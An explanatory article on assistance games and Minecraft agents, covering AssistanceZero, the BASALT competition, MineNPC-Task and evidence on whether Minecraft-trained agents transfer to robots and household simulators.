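In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The goal is θ, the state of the world at time t is sₜ, and the person and the assistant take actions aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ. Together they try to make this expected total as large as possible:

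J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

R is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The person knows θ when choosing actions, while the assistant has to base its choices on the history so far, including everything the person has done. Since the assistant's reward depends on θ, it benefits from learning θ.

Developers usually train chatbots by having people rate their answers. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an answer can earn a high rating by looking helpful when it isn't. In an assistance game, the reward depends instead on the person's real goal, so the agent gains nothing by fooling them. Someone still has to define that goal for training, though, and the quality of the definition limits how satisfied the person will be.

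Earlier assistance games typically had around ten possible goals, while the building version has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The world is 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block, and the goal is a house from a collection people built for the CraftAssist project. The person sees the house as a transparent blueprint over the game, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does.

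Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current state into the goal. The reward for a step that changes the state from s to s′ is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct placement or removal therefore earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1.

### Predicting the house and planning

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant by trial and error using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it stopped placing them. The best of many variants built only 7% of the house.

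AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes the game's history as input and estimates, for every cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house. It is trained on simulated games in which the real house is known. For each cell, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct block. If the correct block is oak planks, the penalty is 0.22 when the network gave them 80% and 2.3 when it gave them 10%.

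Suppose the assistant is considering a plank for an empty cell and thinks it has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is 0.6 when p is 80% and −0.2 when p is 40%, so an assistant looking only one step ahead should place the plank if it is more than 50% sure. Digging is a safe way to start for the same reason. Once the person has outlined a floor, the dirt inside probably has to be removed whatever the floor is made of, while placing a window requires much more specific information.

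To look further ahead, AssistanceZero uses a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program. AlphaZero can simulate sequences of moves because it is given the rules of the game, including how to tell who has won. The building assistant is given neither the person's next move nor the true reward, so its network also predicts what the person will do, and the search estimates each reward by averaging over the possible goals. After each simulated move by the person, the network updates its prediction of the house, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting.

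The assistant practised with a simulated person, which had to behave realistically. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained simulations to earn as much reward as possible, but these built over 95% of a house in five minutes, while real people built 42%. Simulations that only imitated recordings of people made small errors that accumulated, and the best of them built 71% in twenty minutes, compared with 95% for people. A simulation that combined imitation with search built 44% in five minutes and 91% in twenty, so they used it to train the final assistant.

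### Sixteen people and four kinds of help

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant by imitation. It first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict building moves without seeing the goal, much as a coding assistant learns to complete a programmer's code. It then learned to copy an experienced player who had acted as the helper in nine recorded games.

In the human study, 16 participants each received a different house. They built it once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied so that growing familiarity with the house would not favour one assistant, and nobody told participants which assistant they had. The table combines the simulated results with participants' average helpfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

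| Assistant | Simulated person's placements and removals | Share of house built by assistant (simulation) | Rating by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none | none |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% | not tested |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 27% of the work. Real participants also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with it than when working alone. The participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

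The result is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from somebody's actions. It is weaker evidence against imitation in general, because the imitation assistant had only nine games of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as its developers liked. The developers did tune the imitation assistant, trying 540 combinations of training settings, but more recordings might have narrowed the gap. The study also counted actions, and participants who save a quarter of their clicks may still spend time watching the assistant.

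AssistanceZero is not a language model, and the building game has no chat. The assistant can only move, place or break a block, or wait, so it can't ask whether the roof should be flat, and the person can't tell it. The experiment therefore tests collaboration more than language. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots, with messages as the actions and another language model judging whether the person's hidden task is complete. Asking a clarifying question would then be worthwhile if it led to better help later.

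### Tasks that only people can judge

A program can score AssistanceZero because each house has a blueprint. Many requests have no blueprint, and the MineRL BASALT competition, which began in 2021, focused on those. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild et al., 2021) proposed four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build a pen in a village and lead two animals into it, and build a village house. The house had to match the style of its neighbours, and the agent was not to damage the village. Each task came with a one-paragraph description and recordings of people doing it, but no programmed reward.

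Shah and colleagues wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, in which agents learn what people want from demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. Many games are poor tests of this because their design reveals the goal. In some Atari games, an agent that strays from the intended path dies or gets stuck, so an agent driven only by curiosity can score well without being told the goal. In Minecraft, an agent can walk away from the village and nothing happens, so it has to learn from people that they wanted a house.

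People also judged the agents by watching videos of two attempting a task and choosing the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores, much as chess ratings come from wins and losses. The *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that three winning teams in the first year used very different methods and did about equally well. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the second year's scores, where 0 is about average and higher is better.

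| Player | Waterfall | Village house | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 1.94 and 2.42 | 2.28 and 2.34 | 2.17 and 2.43 |
| GoUp (first place) | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.29 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp relied partly on hand-written scripts. Even without a programmed reward, programmers could evidently work out what the judges would like. A team called KAIROS followed the organisers' intentions more closely by learning a reward from people's comparisons of videos. It scored −0.36, slightly below the baseline, but won a separate research prize.

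Human evaluation is slow. The 3,049 comparisons published in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. But the judges could notice things that a check of the blocks would miss. For example, GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as reliably as the human experts, but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. Judges also rated, among other things, whether an agent seemed human and how much harm it did. The harm rating should be interpreted carefully, because an agent that achieves nothing can do well on it.

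These agents are several years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The house task is still a useful contrast to building from a blueprint, because many different houses would satisfy the villagers.

### Requests from players and a memory for answers

BASALT's organisers wrote the requests themselves, whereas *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected them from eight experienced players as they played with a GPT-4o agent. The agent broke each request into a few subtasks, showed the player its plan and wrote Mineflayer code to carry it out. If it lacked a necessary detail, it could ask the player one question.

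The agent also kept a memory throughout the session, recording whether it had seen each fact, heard it from the player or inferred it. In an example of the intended behavior, a player says "remember this as weapon_storage" and later, at the entrance to a mine, asks for a pickaxe. The agent plans a trip to the store, asks whether the player wants iron or diamond, and saves the answer as a preference for similar requests. This is closer to ordinary talk between partners than an IGLU instruction, which a reader could understand without knowing what happened an hour before.

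The players set 44 tasks, which the agent divided into 216 subtasks, and it failed 71 of the subtasks, or 33%. Mohan Doss and colleagues categorize only 52 of the failures. Errors in the code caused 24, while 10 involved items or tools and 5 involved navigation. The other 13 came from misunderstanding the request or what it referred to, such as "the block I'm looking at". Even with ready-made commands to build on, the agent's main trouble was carrying out requests, which suggests that language is not the only hard part left. A newer model would presumably write better code.

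Six of the eight players found the agent's memory helpful, but several wanted corrections to last longer. The players also changed how they spoke, adding coordinates and naming particular tools and furnaces. By simplifying a task, clarifying it or guiding the agent by hand, five players completed one that had failed earlier. When a player simplifies a request, the task counts as a success even though the player has given up part of what they wanted.

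The requests are more natural than those in most benchmarks, though not entirely spontaneous. Players went through demonstrations of what the agent could remember, fetch and gather before choosing their own task, and these probably influenced what they asked for. All eight players were experienced, so the results don't show how a beginner would describe a furnace or a mine.

### What a blueprint leaves out

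The participants in the AssistanceZero study received a house they had not chosen and could not alter, and the goal parameter θ stays constant throughout. People who build for themselves often change their minds when they see the walls go up, like the player who interrupts the tower in the 2019 example. If a person breaks a block from a wall, the assistant should remove the others if the wall was always meant to be lower, but leave them alone if the person has just decided to add a window. Once the plan has changed, the earlier blocks are a less reliable guide to what the person wants now.

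An assistance game with one person also leaves out disagreement between people. Two people sharing a house may want different roofs, and a neighbour may object to both. The person and the assistant can't disagree about goals either, because they have the same reward by definition. Even one person's wishes can conflict. Shah and colleagues imagine that Alice asks an assistant to buy a diamond necklace, without realising that she won't then be able to pay her rent. The instruction is clear, so an IGLU Builder would have no reason to mark it for a question, but a good human assistant would mention the rent before buying the necklace.

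Alice's mistake would also be expensive, whereas a wrong block costs the builder one move to remove. If a wrong action loses c points and a right one still earns 1, the expected reward is p − c(1 − p), so the assistant should act only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, as in the building game, the threshold is 50%. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the assistant needs to be more than 99% sure. For such cases, MineNPC-Task has a fixed rule that the agent must ask for confirmation before it does anything destructive. AssistanceZero had no such rule and could learn from its mistakes, because the person could simply break a misplaced block. An assistant ordering steel beams or cutting into a load-bearing wall would have to find out much more before it acted.

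## Tests of transfer beyond Minecraft

Researchers have taken a few trained models and some methods out of Minecraft and tested them elsewhere. Findings about teamwork in the game can also be compared with results from simulated houses. There is much less evidence on whether the agents that do best in Minecraft also do best in other environments.

### A robot car trained in Minecraft

In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in Minecraft and then used it, without further training, to steer a small robot car. The agent, ROCKET-3, is shown its target outlined in a picture from another viewpoint, rather than told about it in words, and has to work out where the target is relative to itself. If it can't see the target, landmarks that appear in both views can help.

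ROCKET-3 first learned by imitating recorded play. It then practised by trial and error on about 100,000 tasks, such as approaching an object, breaking a block or shooting an animal with a bow. A program generated each task by putting the player in a random place, picking a nearby object from the game's block map and calculating where it would appear on the screen. The program later checked the game's data to see whether the agent had succeeded. The agent saw only images, but its training depended on the game's exact record of where everything was. The practice raised its average success rate in Minecraft from 7% to 28%.

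ROCKET-3 was also tested in three new settings. It collected fruit in the simple 3D game DeepMind Lab, carried injured people to stretchers in a more realistic simulation, and drove a car. A hand-written table translated its actions, so that "forward" moved the car 10 centimetres and "attack" sounded a beeper. Its practice in Minecraft improved results in all three settings.

In the main test with the car, a box hid a yellow ball, and the car had to drive round the box to reach it. ROCKET-3 succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 3 of 12 for the same agent before its trial-and-error practice in Minecraft. This is a good comparison because the two versions differed only in that practice. Both had the same earlier training and the same image-recognition network, which had learned from pictures outside the game. With so few trials, though, a gap at least this large would appear about one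 time in ten even if the two versions were equally good.

The task was also easy by Minecraft's standards, since the best route takes only about 30 steps. The car stopped and waited for each decision, and nothing else in the room moved. When the group put a ball more than 10 metres away in a hallway with white walls and a marble floor, the car kept turning in circles and failed. It did better on a textured carpet. Cai and colleagues suspect the hallway looked too different from anything in the game. The car's camera was also much lower than a Minecraft player's eyes, so the floor filled much of the picture.

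In the rescue simulation, the group attributes some failures to skills that Minecraft doesn't teach, such as opening doors. Minecraft does have doors, but a player opens them with the "use" button, which the translation table left out. Some of these failures may come from the translation rather than the training.

Cai and colleagues also gave the same kind of practice to STEVE-1, an agent that takes written instructions, but its success rate stayed close to zero even in Minecraft. They argue that a phrase like "the red flower" doesn't indicate where to look when the flower is out of sight. Whatever the reason, the test on the car measured spatial skill and provides no evidence about language.

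### Agents that come from other games

More is known about transfer to Minecraft than from it. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays games by viewing the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model, and learned to act in three research environments and seven commercial games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky but not Minecraft.

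Google DeepMind then tested the agent on 50 kinds of MineDojo task, such as gathering coal or fighting a zombie, with 15 different starting points for each. SIMA 2 succeeded at least once in 26 of the 50. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in only two, gathering dirt and fighting a spider. These counts don't measure how often the agents succeeded across all attempts.

For comparison, people who played video games but had never played Minecraft tried 16 of the tasks and succeeded about 19% of the time on their first attempts. Google DeepMind warns against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, because the people often failed by running out of time, whereas the agents tended to explore badly.

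SIMA 2 could have drawn on skills from the other games, on what Gemini already knew about Minecraft, or on both. Knowledge alone is probably not enough, because Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded only 3.2% of the time in the ten training environments before it had learned to use the controls. The improvement also doesn't depend entirely on how much has been written about Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in ASKA, a Viking survival game that first appeared in 2024 and that players have written much less about.

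None of this shows that practice in Minecraft would help an agent in Valheim. Skills learned on a harder task usually carry over to an easier one, but the reverse is less certain. SIMA 2 also navigated photorealistic scenes generated by another model, Genie 3. Google DeepMind gives examples but no success rates, and the agent still used keyboard controls.

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes a similar agent from ByteDance, trained on Minecraft and hundreds of other games. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised its success on Minecraft tasks from 42% to 65%. Some of the gain may come simply from having more data, so the fairest comparison would be with an agent trained on an equal amount of extra Minecraft play.

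ByteDance also tested the agent in games it had never seen. In two of four browser games, its best run beat the best result from a small group of new human players, although the games paused while the model was responding. The agent was trained on a mixture of games, so these tests don't show how much Minecraft contributed to the transfer. Measuring that would require training the agent again without Minecraft.

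### From computer games to robot arms

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model on 259 hours of people playing 20 games, then on robot demonstrations. They compared it with a copy that skipped the game training. A third version also learned from 1,055 hours of YouTube videos with inferred actions, a method VPT had used. The table shows success rates as percentages.

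| Test | No games | Human play | Human play and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated arm) | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Meta-World (simulated arm) | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| Real arm, putting a cube in a box | 70 | 80 | 80 |

The largest gain was on LIBERO's long tasks, where the arm has to do several things in order. The real arm's successes rose from 21 to 24 in 30 attempts with each version, a difference that could easily be chance. The YouTube videos improved navigation but made the results on LIBERO worse. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires more precise examples than inferred actions can provide.

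Minecraft made up 4% of the human play (10 of 259 hours) and about 6% of the YouTube videos. The results support the idea that playing games can prepare a model for robot work, but they would probably be much the same without Minecraft.

Part of the case for blocks comes from a study that didn't use Minecraft. *SpatialBlock* (2026) trained models on 15,000 computer-generated puzzles about stacked blocks. The models then did better than specialised models on questions about real scenes, although their training had included no pictures of real scenes. Models therefore seem able to learn something about space from plain cubes and use it elsewhere. But the study only tested whether the models could answer questions, not whether they could move objects.

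### The missing test for language agents

A direct test of transfer would train a language model in one environment and test it in another, both before and after the training. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) does this for robot arms, training a model by trial and error in LIBERO and testing it in RoboDojo, which has a different simulator and a different robot. Success at picking things up rose from 10.7% to 39.9%, while success at lining up blocks rose only from 13.0% to 17.0%. The training in LIBERO was the only change, so the gains measure how much of it carried over to each task.

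White and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on successful MineCollab runs, and it became much better at cooking, crafting and construction in Minecraft. A transfer test would give the trained and untrained versions the same household task, with the same description of the available tools. If the trained version did better, it would have learned something about working with a partner and not just how to use mindcraft's commands.

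Nobody appears to have published this second half for any language agent trained in Minecraft, but that doesn't mean transfer fails. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how Minecraft agents learn from experience, acknowledges that its results don't establish that the agents are capable in the real world. In the case of the robot car in the marble hallway, somebody did run the test, and the agent failed.

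### Libraries of skills on robots

Voyager saved each program that worked and reused it later. Robotics researchers now build similar libraries, but they didn't necessarily get the idea from Minecraft, since programmers have long kept useful code.

In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), GPT-6 Astra built a library of skills for controlling robots. The researchers then froze the library and gave it to five other models. They also tested it on one-armed and two-armed robots in robosuite, a simulator that was not used to build it. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well with the library as Astra, while results for the other models varied more. The paper concludes that a skill is only useful if the model can use it properly, so even a good library can't make up for a weak model, though a library is easier to transfer than a trained model.

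*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) tested the approach on physical robots at five stations, each with one arm and two cameras. GPT-6 Astra attempted 12 tasks ten times each, and GPT-5.6 Sol was given Astra's skills for the six easiest. To distinguish general skills from memorised solutions, the researchers also tested in simulation an agent that had only the skill saved for a different task.

Voyager's programs could look up the exact position of a block, but these agents had to rely on cameras. GPT-4 could judge whether Voyager had succeeded by reading its inventory, whereas a volunteer beside the robot decided whether each trial had worked. Each trial could last an hour, so Astra's 120 trials could occupy the five stations for a full day. A robot therefore has to build its library from far fewer attempts than Voyager did.

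The two projects show that the design can be used with robots, but not that it helps a robot as much as it helped Voyager. Testing that would require comparing the gain from a library in both settings, using the same model.

### A robotics method inside Minecraft

World models have also moved between games and robots. Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer 4 with robots in mind, but its success at collecting diamonds is evidence only about Minecraft. In *GameWAM*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail what has to change in a move between the two, although their method went from robotics into the game.

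The method, called a world action model, learns to predict what the camera will show next and which actions to take. Researchers had developed it mainly for robot arms working at a table or in a small indoor space. Guo and colleagues trained an existing robotics version, Fast-WAM, on recorded Minecraft play, and then built their own version for games. The table shows each version's success rate, in percent, on more than 800 Minecraft tasks.

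| Kind of task | Fast-WAM | GameWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and handling objects | 41.2 | 47.5 |
| Using menus | 18.4 | 60.0 |
| Fighting | 16.3 | 32.2 |
| Average | 25.2 | 46.6 |

One change was to treat menus separately. Moving the mouse turns the player's head during ordinary play but moves a pointer on the crafting screen, and a model that handles both together can easily confuse them. GameWAM determines at every step whether it is in ordinary play or a menu. It also processes new frames more often, because the view in a game changes faster than the view of a table. It plans 16 actions ahead but carries out only 8 before processing a new frame, and it keeps a compressed memory of earlier frames.

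GameWAM's basic method worked in Minecraft without being adapted to the game, but about half of GameWAM's success depended on that adaptation. The largest gain by far was in menus, which a kitchen robot doesn't have. Moving a method from Minecraft to a robot would presumably take a similar amount of work, on grip and balance instead of menus.

Guo and colleagues also found that the agent's average fell from 46.6% to 39.6% when its predictions of images and actions could influence each other directly. They suggest that robots might have the same problem, since their cameras also show things that are hard to predict, but they leave this for others to test.

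### Teamwork in simulated houses

In MineCollab, larger teams did worse and agents undid each other's work. White and colleagues concluded that communication was the main obstacle. *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark from Meta, studies similar problems in housework. It has 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated houses, with 5,819 different objects.

*Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025), a survey, lists the benchmark's four types of task. One type has no special constraints, one specifies where objects must go, and one specifies the order in which the partners must do things. In the last type, the partners have different abilities, so one of them might have to do all the washing. Minecraft researchers create the same kind of dependence when they give only one agent a pickaxe.

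In PARTNR, a person working with a language model needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together, and 1.1 times as many as one person working alone. A task that took one person 100 steps would take about 110 with the model's help, even though a second person's help would cut it to about 73.

This agrees with MineCollab's finding that a language model can be a poor partner even when it understands the task, but it doesn't establish that the bottleneck is the same. PARTNR attributes the models' trouble to poor coordination, losing track of the task and failing to recover from errors, any of which could happen to partners who communicate perfectly. To test the explanation White and colleagues favour, researchers would have to vary how much the partners need to tell each other, in a house as well as in Minecraft, and see whether performance falls by a similar amount.

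PARTNR is also more like AssistanceZero's experiment than like MineCollab, because one partner is human. AssistanceZero reduced the number of blocks that people had to place and remove, while PARTNR's models increased the number of steps. These results are compatible, because the studies count different things and AssistanceZero had trained on its one task for a long time. Together they show that agents can help or hinder people, depending on the agent and its training.

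The effects of training were more alike in the two environments, and both sets of results suggest that a little training on the task can make up for a large difference in model size. In PARTNR, which tests housework, small language models trained on examples of planning did as well as models nine times larger and responded 8.6 times faster. In MineCollab, which uses Minecraft, the trained Llama 3 8B beat a model about nine times larger at crafting, though not at cooking.

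Slow responses also cause trouble in both Minecraft and robotics. Teams in TickingCollabBench nearly always failed when the game didn't pause for them. *MESA* (2026) measured GPT-6.1-Sol's response times as it controlled a simulated two-armed robot. The model typically took 13 times as long to respond as the robot took to move. The simulator paused during these delays, but a physical robot would have spent most of its time standing still. Such delays are a serious problem when a pan is about to boil over, though they matter little when the robot is stacking plates.

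PARTNR's houses are still simulated. A physical robot may drop a cup or misjudge whether its partner has finished with the sink, and the two then have to sort out problems that PARTNR doesn't measure.

### Comparing the order of agents

Many people use benchmarks to choose between agents. For them, it may not matter that every agent does worse in a kitchen than in Minecraft, as long as the best agent in Minecraft is also the best in the kitchen. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the agents in one environment matches their order in the other, ignoring the size of their scores.

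Suppose that five agents have the following success rates, which are invented for illustration.

| Agent | Minecraft | Kitchen | Rank in Minecraft | Rank in kitchen | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 65% | 45% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 50% | 20% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 30% | 25% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 10% | 5% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is

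ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents. This form of the equation assumes that no two agents tie. Here the squared differences add up to 4, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means one does not help predict the other. In this example the orders are similar, even though most agents lose at least a third of their success rate in the kitchen. Someone who picked agent A for its Minecraft score would get the second-best agent for the kitchen, but it would fail there more than half the time.

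Five agents are too few for much confidence. There are 120 ways to order them, and 8 of these would give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a result this good would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Also, if the agents range from a tiny model to the best of 2026, almost any test will put them in roughly the same order. A more useful study would include many agents of similar ability.

All the agents would also need equivalent tools in each environment. Otherwise, their ranking would partly reflect differences in their tools, as EviCraft's diamond rates showed.

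No study appears to have measured this correlation between Minecraft and either a household simulator or physical robots. *LRR-Bench* (2025) argues indirectly for a connection. It uses Minecraft scenes to ask models how an object or a viewer has moved, and says that the scores are a valid sign of how models would reason about real space. In support, it shows that models recognise Minecraft objects almost perfectly, so their mistakes are not due to strange-looking blocks. But this result doesn't show that the same models would score highest on questions about photographs.

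This gap also exists outside Minecraft. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a review of work on environments for language agents, found well-established ways to check that an environment works correctly but little research on how faithfully environments represent what they simulate.

### What robot navigation has taught researchers

Robotics researchers have measured how well simulators predict results on real robots, and have found that it varies greatly. One early example is point-goal navigation, in which a robot starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point given only by its distance and direction, such as 8 metres ahead and 3 to the left.

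*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) built a virtual copy of a real space, ran the same trials in both, and calculated the correlation between the simulated and real scores, rather than their ranks. With the simulator's usual settings, the correlation for success was only 0.18. The agents had learned to slide along walls, which let them take shortcuts that a real robot couldn't. Tuning the simulator raised the correlation to 0.844.

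A Minecraft character slides along a wall when it walks into it at an angle, but Cai and colleagues report that their car was more likely to get stuck when it turned near an object. An agent that has learned to brush past corners in the game may therefore have a habit that causes problems elsewhere, and its Minecraft score would not show this.

Point-goal navigation also shows how much an agent can depend on a single sensor. By about 2020, simulated agents had nearly solved the task, but they had a perfect reading of their own position at every step. When researchers removed this reading and made the camera and wheels less reliable, the task became hard again because small errors in the agents' estimates of their own movement added up. Better ways of estimating movement later restored most of the lost performance. An agent that uses Mineflayer always has its exact coordinates, which the Gemini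 agents relied on to find the stronghold. A robot indoors would have to work out its own position.

Results in simulation can be a misleading guide to performance on real robots. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared ways of processing images for a robot arm and a robotic hand. The correlation between real results and scores on a general benchmark, CortexBench, was −0.475, so methods that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. The correlation was 0.895 when the researchers used a simulation built to match their real set-up closely.

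In more recent work, simulated results can agree closely with real ones when the tasks match. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real-robot results for picking up objects, based on 752 real tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

These studies suggest that a correlation is specific to a task and set-up, and that researchers have to measure it again when either changes. They give no basis for predicting the correlation for Minecraft. Minecraft isn't designed to match any real room, which is a reason for caution about whether results on navigation and handling objects transfer. Dividing up work and noticing ambiguous requests depend less on how walls and objects behave, so the ranking of agents might transfer better on these tasks, but this is an untested guess.

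Such a test also needs tasks of the right difficulty. *MESA* tested three versions of π0, a model trained to control real robots, in its simulator without further training. They completed between 0.23% and 1.77% of the intermediate steps. *MESA* notes that these scores are too low to rank the models reliably, so they can't show whether the simulator's results match those in the real world. A comparison between Minecraft and a household robot could easily have the same problem, with agents that do well in the game scoring almost zero in the house. Researchers could start with simpler jobs, such as fetching one named object with a partner's help, and make them harder once some agents succeed.
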